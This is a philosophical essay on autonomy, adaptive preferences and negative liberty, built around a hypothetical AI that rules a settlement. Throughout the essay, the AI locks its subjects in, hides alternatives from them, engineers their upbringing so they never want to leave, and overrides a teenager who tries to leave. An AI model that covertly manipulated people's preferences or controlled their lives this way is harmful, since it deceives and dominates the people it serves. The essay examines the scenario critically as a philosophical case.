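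They work less well for the Dara whose upbringing the AI arranged, because it is unclear which version of her should look back. At six she could not have assessed a lesson plan, and at 30 she can do so only by standards the same lessons gave her. Mele points out that Christman's rationality condition, as written, covers only her reflection on how the desire developed, so in principle she could meet it even if she had since become incapable of reasoning. Christman told him he also wanted to require some rationality in the present. That would help with someone the AI had drugged, but not with someone it had taught to reason very well from premises it had chosen.

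Christman's later test for autonomy is whether a person would feel alienated from a want if she considered how she came to have it. Enoch objects that a sufficiently oppressed woman would not feel alienated, so Christman has to call her autonomous. Christman comes close to accepting this. He has also argued that oppression and autonomy can coexist. That position lets outsiders take an oppressed person's judgement seriously, but it gives them little reason to doubt contentment that someone has engineered.

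Alfred Mele's answer relies on cases where someone implants values in another person. In *Autonomous Agents* (1995), Ann is a philosopher who works extremely hard because over many years she has come to value her work above almost everything else. Beth is as gifted but cares about other things too. Their dean wants Beth to produce more, so he secretly has brainwashers give her Ann's values. Beth wakes up devoted to philosophy and endorses her devotion as fully as Ann endorses hers. Mele thinks that only Ann is autonomous with respect to these values. Since the two women now have the same values and endorse them equally, the difference must lie in their pasts.

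Mele holds, roughly, that a person lacks autonomy over a value if she acquired it in a way that bypassed her capacity to control her mental life, she did not arrange the bypassing herself, and she is practically unable to get rid of the value. He makes an exception if she had other values that were not implanted in this way and would support her identifying with it.

This condition clearly covers an AI that erased an adult's wish to leave. It is harder to apply to a child, who has little control over her mental life for anyone to bypass. The brainwashers overrode values that Beth already had, but Dara had none at birth. The condition could still apply to Dara's schooling as her judgement developed. A teacher would have bypassed that judgement by removing every story in which somebody leaves, but not by arguing with her at 12 about whether people should be free to leave and answering her questions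 honestly.

### Influence that has to stay hidden

Colburn defines autonomy as deciding for oneself what is valuable and living in accordance with that decision. Deciding for oneself requires endorsement and independence. A person meets the endorsement condition if she would judge some things valuable when she thought about what to pursue in life. She need not actually have thought about it. A gifted geneticist and pianist who drifts into cancer research may endorse that career just by getting on with the work. A person meets the independence condition if her reflection is free of factors that limit how far she can be said to decide for herself.

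Covert influence violates independence. The explanation of a want is covert if it has to stay hidden from the person, because it would no longer explain her want if she knew about it. Colburn borrows an example from the philosopher Roger Crisp, in which a cinema flashes single frames advertising ice cream during a film. People leave their seats wanting ice cream and think they want it because it is delicious. If someone told them about the frames, some might still want it for reasons of their own, while others might come to see the desire as an unwanted craving. Either way, the frames would no longer explain a want that they sincerely took to be their own.

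For Colburn, the fault is that the person's account of herself becomes irrelevant. If Colburn says he plays the harp because playing it well is worthwhile, an outsider explaining his playing will normally say much the same. But nobody explains a brainwashed cult member's faith by repeating her story of how she discovered the truth.

Bruckner (2011), in *Colburn on Covert Influences*, replies that this argument does not show that anything is wrong with preferences formed in this way. A want with a hidden cause may be worth keeping, so a covert explanation seems a better reason to re-examine a want than to dismiss it. Colburn has since relied more heavily on the idea of covert influence. In 2011 he left open whether avoiding it was enough for independence, but Colburn (2015), in *Authenticity and the Third-Person Perspective*, calls preferences authentic if and only if they have no covert explanation.

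Much therefore depends on an AI's methods. Subliminal messages stop working in the same way once people know about them, but praise, habit and good company often keep working. A woman may know that her parents took her to church so that she would believe, and still believe. An AI that used methods like these could pass Colburn's test while aiming at the same result as one that used hypnosis.

The version of Dara who has never encountered the idea of another life poses a different problem. If she is content because she knows of no alternative, she cannot learn the reason for her contentment without learning that an alternative exists. Her contentment therefore has a covert explanation under a literal reading of the definition, but so does a medieval peasant's lack of interest in antibiotics. Colburn is concerned with commitments that a person has formed, so he probably would not count a wish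 that has never occurred to her.

### Injustice in a want's history

Enoch doubts that any morally neutral description can separate the ways of forming preferences that damage autonomy from those that don't. He proposes that a preference is less than fully autonomous if unjust conditions, ones that violate the person's own rights or entitlements, shaped it in the appropriate way. This condition covers a preference shaped by an orchestra's refusal to accept women, but not one shaped by an injury.

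The words "in the appropriate way" matter. Enoch imagines that someone kidnaps him and keeps him for years in a room with little besides a piano. He learns to love playing and still loves it after his release. The kidnapping helped cause this preference, but the preference seems to be his own, because the injustice was incidental to how he came to love playing. Dara's fondness for the orchard may be similar. She would probably love it just as much if she had grown up beside it with the gates open. Her lack of interest in leaving is different, because the locked gates themselves helped produce it.

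Enoch treats autonomy as a matter of degree. The more serious an injustice was, and the more it shaped a preference, the less autonomous that preference is. He does not offer a full definition, and allows that false beliefs or inner conflict can also make a preference less autonomous. He adds that calling a preference less autonomous does not insult the person who holds it, because the fault lies in her situation.

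Pettigrew offers two counterexamples. In the first, a gay man in a violently homophobic society values self-reliance but finds that he cannot change his society alone. He grudgingly joins a group of activists and eventually comes to prefer working with them to acting alone. Injustice shaped that preference, but it hardly seems less his own. In the second, a society disciplines girls when they are cruel or selfish but never corrects boys, because it wrongly believes that boys are innately wise. The girls grow up with better values than the boys, and Pettigrew is reluctant to call the girls less autonomous.

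He also suspects Enoch of arguing in a circle. A system is oppressive partly because it leaves people's wants unsatisfied, or satisfies only wants they formed under oppression. But whether they formed their wants under oppression depends on whether the system is oppressive. Pettigrew asks what Enoch could say about a system perfectly designed to produce the wants it then satisfies. An AI that brought up contented subjects would be such a system.

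Enoch can break the circle if something about the AI's rule is unjust whatever its subjects want. Forcibly stopping a 16-year-old from leaving, with no prospect of ever being allowed to, is a plausible example. An example is harder to find for the woman whose upbringing the AI arranged, because it never refused her anything she wanted. Enoch rules out manipulation, the obvious complaint, as the relevant injustice, because the injustice would then consist in the damage to autonomy that it is meant to explain. He would have to point to some other wrong, such as keeping true information from her or ruling her with no possibility of appeal.

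In *Consent and the Formation of Preferences* (Blog of the APA, 2026), Pettigrew suggests distinguishing among wants formed under unjust pressure by how much room the process left for a person's own agency, and what resources it gave her to use that room. In one example, Holt, who never wanted children, has one to avoid social penalties and an unhappy partner. Caring for the child draws Holt's attention to things that had once seemed tedious, such as imaginative play, and Holt comes to value being a parent. Pettigrew thinks Holt could give fully effective consent to having a second child. Someone who adopts the preferences her society demands, so that she won't slip up and be punished, has much less room to make up her own mind. Someone who hears only one view from every book, film and teacher may have the room but lacks the resources to use it, such as other ways of thinking.

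The Dara who tried to leave at 16 could therefore be like Holt if years of work in the orchard changed how she saw it. If she instead gave up because the AI could read her thoughts and punished discontent, she would be much less autonomous, though just as sincere.

### The tests applied to Dara

| Test | She has never met the idea of another life | She tried to leave at 16 and lost interest | The AI arranged her upbringing | She studied life outside and prefers to stay |
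|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frankfurt: she wants this want to move her | Passes, if she cares at all which wants move her | Passes, if she is glad she lost interest | Passes | Passes |
| Dworkin: she can review the want, and nothing has subverted her judgement | Unclear, as she has little to compare her life with | Passes, unless pressure subverted her judgement | Fails, if the schooling subverted her judgement | Passes |
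| Christman: she would not have resisted the want's development | Unclear until she learns what she has missed | Fails if she deceived herself | Passes, if the schooling did not inhibit reflection | Passes |
| Mele: nobody implanted it by bypassing her judgement | Passes, unless someone kept the idea from her | Passes, unless the AI altered her directly | Fails, if the schooling worked around her judgement and she cannot give the want up | Passes |
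| Colburn: its explanation does not have to stay hidden from her | Unclear, because a missing wish may not count | Fails if she is like the fox | Fails only if the shaping depends on secrecy | Passes, unless the locked gates swayed her without her knowing |
| Enoch: injustice against her did not shape it | Fails, if an unjust rule is why the idea is missing | Fails, if the AI's rule is unjust | Fails, if the AI wronged her in some way besides the shaping | Passes, unless the locked gates swayed her |

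The tests differ most over the woman whose upbringing the AI arranged. Frankfurt must accept her wants, because he looks only at how they fit together now. Christman may have to accept them too, because he relies on her own reaction to her past. Mele and Colburn can reject them only if the AI used certain methods. Enoch can reject them whatever methods it used, but he must first show that the AI wronged her. None of the five philosophers who look beyond present endorsement can condemn a skilful and open upbringing without a further argument about judgement, rights or both.

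The woman who studied life outside passes every test if she had honest books and the gates did not sway her. Enoch's analysis suggests also asking whether she would still prefer to stay if she could leave safely, because that preference would be a judgement about the two lives. If she prefers to stay only because she might be caught at the gate, her preference is sensible, but she is resigned to the guards rather than content with the settlement.

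### Whether any upbringing would pass

Even a child of free parents does not choose her first language, her neighbours or the stories she hears, and these help to form the standards by which she later judges her wants. If a want is autonomous only when nothing unchosen helped to form it, nobody has an autonomous want and Dara is no worse off than anyone else. Pettigrew notes that even the most privileged people form nearly all their preferences in response to their situation, and warns that if this always removed autonomy, there would be little presumption against interfering with anybody. Even a milder test that requires reflection may be too strict. In *Autonomy, Self Knowledge, and Liberal Legitimacy*, Christman acknowledges that such a requirement seems to assume more self-knowledge than most people can achieve.

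One reply is that a person's wants are her own if she can later revise them, wherever they came from. A man from a devout family who reads critics of his faith, and knows people who have left it, can keep the faith or give it up. The Dara who has never come across the idea of another life may be able to revise her wants but have nothing to prompt her to. If a few adults from the AI's schools came to question what they had learned there, that would be some evidence of openness. But an AI could let people change their minds about almost everything, including work, music and religion, while making sure that nobody seriously thought of leaving. People would have to be able to revise the particular want in question. The ability to revise a want also cannot be the whole test of whether it is one's own, since few parents could stop loving their children even if they tried, and nobody thinks that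 this love is less their own.

Another reply is that ordinary upbringing has no single designer. Parents, teachers, friends and writers pull a child in different directions, and none of them controls the result, whereas an AI might control all of it. Yet two girls in different settlements could hear the same stories and grow up with the same wants, one because the AI had planned it and the other because children liked those stories. It may seem arbitrary to say that only the second girl's wants are her own.

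The girls do differ in what would have happened if they had been more curious. If the girl in the planned settlement had found an old map at nine and begun to ask about the coast, the AI would have adjusted her lessons until she stopped. The other girl could have gone on asking. Very little that the first girl noticed or thought could have changed what she came to want, which is a good reason to say she had less part in forming her wants. By the same reasoning, the children of domineering parents have less autonomy than other children, which is plausible. But few parents can keep up such control once a child has teachers and friends, and none can extend it to everyone she will ever meet.

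Enoch would reply that an ordinary upbringing, though unchosen, need not violate a child's rights. This also helps to show which of Dara's wants are autonomous. Somebody had to feed and teach her, and any decent guardian would have stopped her from wandering off at six. Those parts of her upbringing wronged her no more than a good parent's care would have. Hiding books from her as a teenager, or keeping the gates shut at 30, is much harder to defend. So she could be fully autonomous in her friendships and her taste in music but not in her indifference to leaving.

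On a demanding theory of justice, many free people's wants would be less than fully autonomous too. Enoch accepts this, and says it is a worry about politics, not about his theory. Autonomy comes in degrees, so free people need not be in the same position as Dara.

### If the AI tells people how it shaped them

Suppose that when Dara turns 18, the AI tells her that it chose her books and companions so that she would never want to leave, and it shows her the plans. She reads them carefully and says she is grateful, because she would otherwise have been restless and unhappy.

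If she still wants to stay after learning everything, her want may well pass Colburn's test, because its explanation does not depend on her ignorance. Christman would also have reason to accept her want as autonomous, because she has now considered how it arose and does not object. For Mele, telling her does not change how the want was formed, and what matters is whether she can now give it up.

Enoch allows that a person can make a preference her own, even if injustice produced it. She may have to understand what was wrong with its origin and then endorse it "with her eyes wide open". But he adds that her motives for endorsing it must not have the same defect. If the AI also raised Dara to be grateful for its guidance, her gratitude is another product of that upbringing, so disclosure alone does not make the preference her own. The AI could be completely honest without risking her endorsement,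 because it had prepared her to welcome the truth.

Requiring every one of her motives to have a spotless history would be too strict, because someone who had grown up entirely under an unjust rule could then never make any want her own. It might be enough for her to judge the AI by a standard that it had not taught her for that purpose. For example, she may have learned from a friend's lie how much she minds being deceived, and could ask whether the AI deceived her in the same way by selecting her books.

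One could also find out whether she would object to anything. Suppose the AI told her that it had made her dislike her brother to keep the two of them from forming their own household. If she were grateful for that too, her gratitude would show only that she approved of whatever the AI did. If she were angry about her brother but calm about the books, her calm would be better evidence that she had really judged the matter.

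The timing of disclosure also matters, because a girl who learns at 12 what her lessons are for can still argue with them, but a woman who learns at 30 can only decide what to think of the result. On Pettigrew's account, the truth about her past would give Dara room to reconsider, but she would still need the resources to do it, namely the missing books and people who disagreed with the AI. With both, she would be much closer to the woman who studied life outside, though the AI would still have taught her how to read.

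## Whether the subjects are autonomous, judged by their situation

If the AI gave Dara the missing books and let critics argue with her for a year, and she still wanted to stay, her desire to stay would pass most procedural tests of autonomy. The gates would still be locked, though, and defenders of relational theories of autonomy disagree about whether that matters in itself.

*Reconsidering Relational Autonomy* (Baumann 2008) distinguishes causally relational accounts, on which a person's relationships and surroundings help her develop and exercise autonomy, from constitutively relational accounts, on which they are part of what autonomy is. Few people would dispute the causal claim, since children learn to weigh reasons from parents, teachers and friends. The constitutive claim is more controversial because it implies that two people with exactly the same thoughts could differ in autonomy.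 Suppose Dara has a double in another settlement, with the same memories and the same wish to stay, whose AI would open the gates if she asked. Neither woman has ever asked. If relationships and surroundings only help to cause autonomy, the two women are equally autonomous, but if they are part of it, Dara may be less autonomous than her double.

### Control over one's life

Oshana (1998), in *Personal Autonomy and Society*, defends the constitutive claim. She rejects theories that consider only a person's psychology, and argues that people are autonomous only if they stand in certain social relations to those around them. On her view, a willing slave lacks autonomy, however sincerely he accepts his position.

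Oshana developed this view in a 2006 book. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy* describes her conception as "global", because it concerns how a person's life goes over time rather than whether a particular want is her own. To be autonomous, a person must be rationally competent and have the power and authority, in practice, to direct the most important matters in her life by values she has set for herself. Khader (2020), in *The Feminist Case Against Relational Autonomy*, lists some of Oshana's conditions. A person must be able to pursue goals that differ from those of anyone who dominates her, and must have a wide range of rights and options, including enough options that nobody can force her to look after others.

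A medieval serf fails these conditions because the lord of the manor controls the routine aspects of his life. A woman under Taliban rule also fails them because she may not support herself, has no legal custody of her children and cannot travel without permission and a male relative. Another of Oshana's examples is the Deferential Wife, taken from the philosopher Thomas Hill, who wears the clothes her husband likes, moves to a new city for his job and counts her own wishes as less important than his. Oshana says the wife lacks autonomy "not because she wants to be subservient, but because she is subservient".

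Conversely, Oshana thinks that a competent prisoner becomes autonomous on his release even if he would rather go back to his cell. She objects to the power that other people have over someone, regardless of what that person wants. This lets her answer what Walsh, in *Substantive or Procedural Autonomy*, calls the paradox of the willing slave. If autonomy is a matter of choice, it is hard to say whether someone who chooses not to choose is autonomous. Oshana can say that the choice was the slave's own but that the resulting life is not autonomous.

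All five Daras fail her test, including the one who is only pretending to be content. Leaving, changing a rule and having a child are important matters in anyone's life, and the AI decides all three. As with domination, it makes no difference whether the AI has ever refused any of them anything. A young man in a district where the police may search anyone they like is not secure from interference, even on days when they leave him alone.

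### Enough options worth having

Joseph Raz, in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), also makes a person's situation part of her autonomy, but he pays more attention to the options she has. He sets three conditions: adequate mental abilities, freedom from coercion and manipulation, and an adequate range of options. He illustrates the last condition with two examples. A man trapped in a pit can make only trivial choices, such as when to sleep or when to move to the other side. A woman shares a desert island with a carnivorous animal that is hunting her, so every choice she makes is about staying alive. Raz concludes that a person's options must include some that matter and must be reasonably varied.

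Dara is much better off than either of them. If she can choose her work and her friends, she may have more options than many peasants had. An AI could give her more by opening a theatre or a university while keeping the gates locked. Raz's strongest complaint would therefore be about coercion and manipulation, at least for the woman the AI stopped at 16 and the woman whose schooling it planned. *Revisiting Raz on Autonomy* finds that the place he gives to coercion makes his account deeply relational, perhaps more so than other readers have noticed.

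An AI that cared about its subjects might also remove every option it considered bad. Raz would not count this as a loss, because he thinks autonomy is valuable only in the pursuit of good things. *Revisiting Raz on Autonomy* calls this claim too strong, and Wall argues in *Autonomy and Options* that some people have an adequate range of options only if it includes immoral ones. If the AI made it impossible to break a promise, for example, Dara would get little credit for keeping hers.

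Terlazzo (2016), in *Conceptualizing Adaptive Preferences Respectfully*, places requirements on the options available to a person but not on the one she prefers. Terlazzo can therefore say that someone's circumstances have left her with too little autonomy without denying that an autonomous person could want the same thing. Dara's wish to spend her life in the orchard could be fully autonomous, provided she had considered it alongside other good lives that were really open to her.

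The woman who studied life outside has not quite done this, because she has read about other lives but could not have lived any of them. If the AI unlocked the gates and she thought it over and stayed, her preference would pass. Under Khader's definition, her preference might not count as adaptive even with the gates locked, since the definition depends on what she would have wanted in better conditions. Terlazzo's requirement avoids that guess, but somebody must decide which alternatives are good and how many are enough. The AI might offer Dara a place in either of two other pleasant settlements, which could satisfy a requirement about options but would not satisfy Oshana, because the AI could withdraw the offer at any time.

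### Self-worth and answering for oneself

Other philosophers look for damage that domination does to the person herself. Paul Benson describes an excitable, imaginative woman whose husband, a doctor, treats her passionate nature as a sign of mental instability. She trusts him and the medical science of her time, so she comes to believe that her judgement is worthless. She can still reason well, and she doesn't resist this new view of herself, because she thinks there are good grounds for it. Benson argues that she has still lost autonomy, because an autonomous person must regard herself as competent to answer for her own conduct.

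An AI could have the same effect on people without insulting them. A child who grew up with an AI teacher better than her at everything might stop forming her own opinions. The AI's low opinion of human abilities might also be accurate, whereas the doctor was wrong about his wife. But knowing less than someone else does not make a person unfit to run her own life. A patient knows less than her surgeon and still decides whether to have the operation. By Benson's standard, Dara would lose autonomy only if she concluded from the AI's greater knowledge that she was not answerable for her own choices.

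Dara could also have plenty of self-worth but measure it by the wrong standard. Benson describes a popular and successful student of 18 who feels bad about herself because she does not have "the right look", and spends a lot of time and money trying to get it. The philosopher Natalie Stoljar points out that this student can meet Benson's condition, because she accepts the fashion industry's norms and feels competent to answer for herself by them. Dara would meet it too if she were proud of never having troubled the AI with a request.

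Stoljar therefore wanted a stronger condition. In work published in 2000, she considered a theory seriously defective if it counted a woman as autonomous for reflectively endorsing the idea that wives should submit. Some philosophers avoid this result by limiting what an autonomous person can want, so that nobody can autonomously prefer to be a slave. On such a theory, Dara could autonomously love the orchard but could not autonomously want the AI to rule her. Stoljar's later proposal, which Khader discusses, concerns people's circumstances instead. To be autonomous, people must be able to defy oppressive norms without losing anything by it. Dara would fail this condition if people lost their place in the orchard for asking to leave.

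Andrea Westlund thinks that autonomous people can want anything, but are disposed to answer for their commitments when others challenge them. She imagines two fundamentalist women who both accept a subordinate position, and counts as autonomous only the one who is prepared to take up her critics' points, even if they do not convince her. If a visitor asked Dara why she wanted no say in the rules, she might reply to every question that the AI knew best, or she might give reasons of her own and admit that one of his points bothered her.

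An advantage of this test is that an outsider can try it by talking to her. Fluent answers would prove little, however, since the AI could have taught her how to answer all the obvious questions. The outsider would learn more by asking a question the AI had not expected. He would also have to allow for fear, which could make a thoughtful woman sound as if she were reciting.

Catriona Mackenzie treats these theories as describing different dimensions of autonomy. Self-determination is having the opportunities to make and carry out important decisions, self-governance is having the skills to do so, and self-authorization is regarding oneself as entitled to decide. The table applies the three dimensions to Dara.

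| Dara's history | Self-determination | Self-governance | Self-authorization |
|---|---|---|---|
| She has never met the idea of another life | Very limited | Probably sound, but she has never used it on this question | Could be strong |
| She tried to leave at 16 and lost interest | Very limited | Weaker if she deceived herself | At risk, because the AI overruled her |
| The AI arranged her upbringing | Very limited | Weaker if her schooling narrowed what she could imagine | Weak if she learned to distrust her own judgement |
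| She studied life outside and prefers to stay | Very limited | Strong | Strong |
| She is pretending | Very limited | Strong | Strong, though she has to hide it |

Mackenzie's scheme shows what each woman lacks, but it does not settle whether a person can be autonomous with only two of its three dimensions. Anyone who calls Dara "not autonomous" should therefore say which dimension she lacks.

### The same verdict for every Dara

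On Oshana's theory, neither the woman whose upbringing the AI arranged nor the woman who studied life outside is autonomous. This can look like a mistake, because the second woman has examined her life with care, while the first may never have had a thought about leaving that the AI did not plan. If the AI replaced its manipulative schools with honest teaching, that would surely be an improvement, yet every pupil would still lack autonomy in Oshana's sense.

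She could reply that the verdict is the same because the gates are the same. She is judging whether people run their own lives, and an honest education does not give Dara control over where she lives or whether she has children. If it did, an AI could make its prisoners autonomous just by teaching them well. The Stanford Encyclopedia also notes that, on this approach, even slaves could have "local" autonomy, meaning autonomy with respect to particular wants. The woman who studied life outside could be locally autonomous in wanting to stay, while the woman with the planned upbringing might not be. Honest schools would therefore increase local autonomy without changing global autonomy.

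The distinction also helps Oshana answer an objection from Diana Meyers, who says that some people are "firebrand, adventure-loving resisters" who thrive on defying their society. Frederick Douglass seems a good example, and it would be strange to say that he did not know his own mind. Oshana can avoid this by saying that Douglass's plans to escape were entirely his own, even though his master still controlled most of his life.

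So the identical verdicts are a flaw only if we expect a single theory to answer both questions. But they do mean that we can't use Oshana's theory to judge whether Dara's contentment is genuine or her own.

### Whether these theories impose an ideal

Humphries (2025) observes in *Defending Relational Autonomy* that critics often think accounts like Oshana's are especially open to charges of paternalism and perfectionism, the view that some things are good for people whether or not they want them. Christman objects that, on such accounts, someone who reflects at length on her values and affirms them wholeheartedly may still count as lacking autonomy because a philosopher disapproves of those values. *The Politics of Persons*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, gives the example of a military code of honour that demands unconditional obedience to superiors. Christman also argues that Oshana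 has built equality into her definition of autonomy, so that only an egalitarian society could contain autonomous people.

Oshana accepts that her account is perfectionist in a sense, but adds that other values can outweigh autonomy. Stoljar disputes the objection, arguing that someone can believe certain things are objectively good without believing that the state should promote them. Oshana may also be claiming only that anyone who wants people to be autonomous must want them to have a certain kind of equality. Even a state that favoured some ideals could respect people who rejected them. A committee, for example, can respect its members by hearing and answering their reasons without adopting everyone's view.

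The objection has less force against unlocking the gates than against telling Dara how to live, because she could still stay once they were open. But she might not share the ideal of running one's own life. *Islamist Women's Agency and Relational Autonomy* applies Oshana's and Westlund's theories to participants in Egypt's Women's Mosque Movement, who aim to perfect their moral capacity, and argues that an ideal of self-government cannot explain what they are doing. If Dara thought of obedience as a discipline that made her a better person, she too might find the question of her autonomy irrelevant. She would have no more control over her life, though the lack of it might matter less to her.

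### Whether they dismiss what people say

In *Minds of Their Own*, Narayan (2002) objects to two stereotypes of women in other cultures. The "prisoner of patriarchy" suffers oppression entirely against her will, and the "dupe of patriarchy" goes along with it because she doesn't understand it. Narayan describes the Pirzadi, a community of Sufi women in India who live largely in seclusion and veil in public. They know this limits their education and makes them dependent on men, but they also value the modesty it expresses and the standing it gives them among other Muslim women. As Khader explains, some of them depend on income from a shrine, which attracts visitors partly because the women are visibly pure. They are striking a bargain within limits they did not choose, and an outsider who closed the shrine to free them would leave them worse off.

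Narayan considers a choice autonomous if the person making it is a normal adult who has no serious cognitive or emotional impairment and is not outright coerced. By this standard, Dara's choice of work and friends is probably autonomous. Her staying in the settlement is harder to classify, because the AI has left her no decision to make about leaving, whereas a woman who stays secluded to keep her income still chooses between two bad options. Narayan intends the standard partly to limit when a state may interfere with people's choices, but in Dara's settlement the AI has already interfered.

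Khader makes the most damaging objection. Respect for autonomy is the usual reason for not overruling people for their own good. If oppressed people by definition have less autonomy than their oppressors, they have less protection from being overruled. Oshana accepts part of this conclusion, since she thinks strong paternalistic intervention is sometimes necessary to preserve a competent person's autonomy. In Dara's settlement, the AI could lock its subjects in and then say that they lacked autonomy as a result, so it had no duty to defer to their wishes.

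Defenders of relational theories have several replies. Oshana says that social conditions, not a definition, reduce people's autonomy. Mackenzie says that people's rationality, not their autonomy, protects them from coercion. Stoljar says that her theory calls for giving people opportunities, not forcing people to use them. Khader answers that providing some opportunities requires force. For example, the best way to give people the opportunity to avoid rubella is compulsory vaccination. She also finds it ad hoc to extend the meaning of autonomy and then assign its traditional role of limiting coercion to something else. Mackenzie would have to explain why self-governance should outweigh self-determination when the two conflict.

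Options and self-governance could easily conflict for Dara. If the gates opened and half the settlement left, the orchard might fail, and her friends might be among those who went. She would have many more options but would have lost the life she cared about. Khader worries that treating options and self-governance as parts of the same good makes it too easy to count the new options as compensation and overlook the loss. This is a reason to ask Dara how the gates should open and what she would need afterwards. It is a weaker reason to keep the gates locked, because others may want to leave, and her attachment to the orchard gives her no right to keep them there.

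Terlazzo (2014), in *The Perfectionism of Nussbaum's Adaptive Preferences*, distinguishes two kinds of respect owed to people. Rescuers would deny Dara the first kind, primary recognition respect, if they forced her to live by their idea of a good life. Even without forcing her, they would deny her the second kind, secondary recognition respect, if they set up a government whose official list of human goods treated a preference like hers as worthless. Terlazzo hopes to avoid both failures of respect by putting the requirement on options. The rescuers could then tell Dara that the AI had given her too little to choose from, without telling her that she had chosen badly.

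### Autonomy or freedom

Khader doubts that counting opportunities as part of autonomy adds anything, since everyone already agrees that lacking them harms people. She imagines a girl who is excluded from an advanced mathematics class because of her sex and ends up taking it only because she went to the wrong room. If having opportunities is part of autonomy, the girl seems to have exercised her autonomy by accident, but most people would say she was lucky. Similarly, if a gate broke and Dara followed a lost dog through it, she would be outside, but her own will would have had little to do with it.

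Autonomy in Oshana's and Raz's sense depends on whether a person can shape her life as a whole. Oshana requires that nobody dominate the autonomous person, but domination is only one of the things that can prevent someone from shaping her life, so autonomy does not seem to be quite the same as freedom from domination. No one rules Raz's hounded woman or threatens to interfere with her, yet she cannot make much of a life for herself. Someone could also be subject to an official's whims in a minor matter, such as where he may park his cart, and still run his life as he pleased.

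For Dara, though, domination is the main obstacle. She isn't in a pit, and no animal is hunting her. If her self-respect and her judgement are sound, she lacks only control over a few decisions that the AI has kept for itself. Her wish to stay may be her own, but the AI still controls where she lives. Saying both is clearer than giving a single answer about whether she is autonomous.

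## Whether contentment makes the subjects freer

On one old and influential view, a person is free as long as nobody stops her from doing what she wants. The AI decides where Dara lives, and the gates are locked, but she does not want to leave, so on this view she is free. The view implies that people can become freer by wanting less. A slave who wanted only what his master allowed would be perfectly free, which is why the contented slave is a standard problem for the view.

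### The locked tennis court

The English philosopher Thomas Hobbes held a view of this kind in the seventeenth century. Pettit (2009), in *The Open-Doors Model of Freedom*, quotes Hobbes's description of a freeman as someone who "is not hindered to do what he has a will to". Bishop John Bramhall, who debated free will with Hobbes, asked him about a man who is deciding whether to play tennis and does not know that the door of the court is locked. Hobbes replied that the door is no impediment to the man until he has a will to play. Hobbes took an impediment to be something that opposes a person's efforts, so a man who makes no effort to play is not impeded.

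In *Leviathan*, Hobbes defines liberty as the absence of external impediments to motion, and he applies this even to inanimate things (quoted in the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of *Hobbes and Republican Liberty*). Water held in by a bank lacks liberty because it would otherwise spread. At 16, Dara was like the water, because she was pushing against the gates. At 30 she has stopped pushing, so there is no motion for the gates to impede.

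This gives an odd result for the Dara who studied life outside. While she was making up her mind, the gates did not impede her. She chose to stay and so remained free, but she would have become unfree as soon as she decided to leave. Honest information could also make people less free. If a traveller described the coast so well that Dara longed to see it, she would become less free, although he had told her only the truth and the AI had done nothing new.

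### Berlin's open doors

The philosopher Isaiah Berlin, who made the term "negative liberty" famous in a 1958 lecture, at first described it similarly, as the absence of obstacles to what a person wants. He corrected this when he republished the lecture in 1969, because he saw that if Hobbes were right, a prisoner could free himself by learning to like his cell: "I need only contract or extinguish my wishes and I am made free."

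Berlin compared a person's options to doors. How free she is depends on how many doors are open to her, what they lead to and how far open they are, but not on which she wants to go through. Pettit adds that someone can lock a door, jam it or conceal it. The AI locked the gates against the Dara who tried to leave at 16. If it had instead let people leave but taken away their place in the orchard for asking, it would have jammed the gates. If it kept the idea of another life out of every book, it also concealed the gates from the Dara who has never come across that idea. On Berlin's view, none of the five is free to leave, and the pretender is no less free than the rest.

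Most later defenders of negative liberty agree with him. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Positive and Negative Liberty* (2003), they define it as not being prevented from doing whatever one might want to do, including things one does not want to do now. They can then say that a contented slave feels free but is not, and that a free person can be miserable.

Pettit, who published a longer version of his lecture as an article in 2011, turns Berlin's remark about the prisoner into an argument. Applied to Dara, it has six steps:

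1. Suppose that a person is free in a choice as long as nobody stops her from doing what she wants.
2. The AI stops everyone who tries to leave and nobody who stays.
3. If Dara wants to leave, she is therefore unfree in the choice between leaving and staying.
4. If she comes to want to stay, she is free in that choice.
5. So she can make herself free by changing what she wants, while the AI guards the gates exactly as before.
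6. That is absurd, so the supposition is false.

Hobbes would have to deny that this is absurd. He could point out that Dara's life has changed, since nobody will drag her back from the gates again. But the only change is in how often the AI uses its power, and a ruler could achieve the same by frightening or drugging people. If contentment made Dara freer, then sedating prisoners could make them freer too.

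### The chance of being stopped

Pettit also states the disagreement in terms of probability. Let A be leaving and B staying. P(A) is the probability that Dara tries to leave, and P(Int if A) is the probability that the AI would interfere if she did. On Hobbes's view, she is more likely to be free the lower this sum is:

P(A) × P(Int if A) + P(B) × P(Int if B)

The sum is the overall probability that the AI interferes with Dara. Suppose the AI always stops people from leaving and never stops them from staying. If there is a 0.6 chance that Dara tries to leave, the sum is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6. Once she is certain to stay, it falls to 0 × 1 + 1 × 0 = 0, but P(Int if A), the probability of interference if she tries to leave, is still 1. Berlin requires both P(Int if A) and P(Int if B) to be low, whatever Dara is likely to do, so by his standard she is no freer than before.

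A settlement where guards turn back nobody at the gates may be no freer than one where they turn back 300 people a year, because its guards may be just as strict and have nobody to stop. It would be easy to make Hobbes's mistake and judge it freer from the numbers alone. To compare the two, a visitor would need to know what happened to the last person who tried to get past the guards.

Contentment may still make some difference. In the 2011 article, Pettit concedes that interference may be worse, even in terms of freedom, when it also frustrates what a person wants. The pretender would then lose more freedom than the Dara who is happy to stay, even though the gates are shut to both. This seems right about a girl whom guards are holding by the arms. But on this view contentment could only make Dara's unfreedom less severe, not make her free to leave.

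### Retreating from one's wants

Some philosophers think that freedom depends less on which options are open to a person than on whether she is in control of herself. They could accept that Dara gained freedom when she stopped wanting to leave. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this idea, which Berlin called positive liberty, with a smoker who drives to a tobacco shop although the detour will make her miss a train. No one else is preventing her from catching it, but she is controlled by her craving. At 16, Dara may have been so preoccupied with the gates that she could not read, sleep or enjoy her friends. If so, losing the wish to leave would have freed her to do these things.

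The legal philosopher Gerald MacCallum offered a way to separate such gains from the loss. He argued in 1967 that every claim about freedom concerns a person, something that might prevent her from acting, and something she might do or become. Dara can be free from an obsession, and so free to enjoy her evenings, while the gates still make her unfree to leave.

Berlin was wary of going further. He compared giving up a frustrated desire to ending the pain of a wounded leg by cutting the leg off. Stoics, ascetics and Buddhist sages carry this furthest, and Berlin called it a retreat into an "inner citadel", where nothing outside can touch the person. Retreating may be an admirable way to bear a life one can't change, but people often do it because someone has restricted them, and calling the result freedom would hide that. It is even harder to call Dara free if the AI removed the desire, because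 then Dara did not master it.

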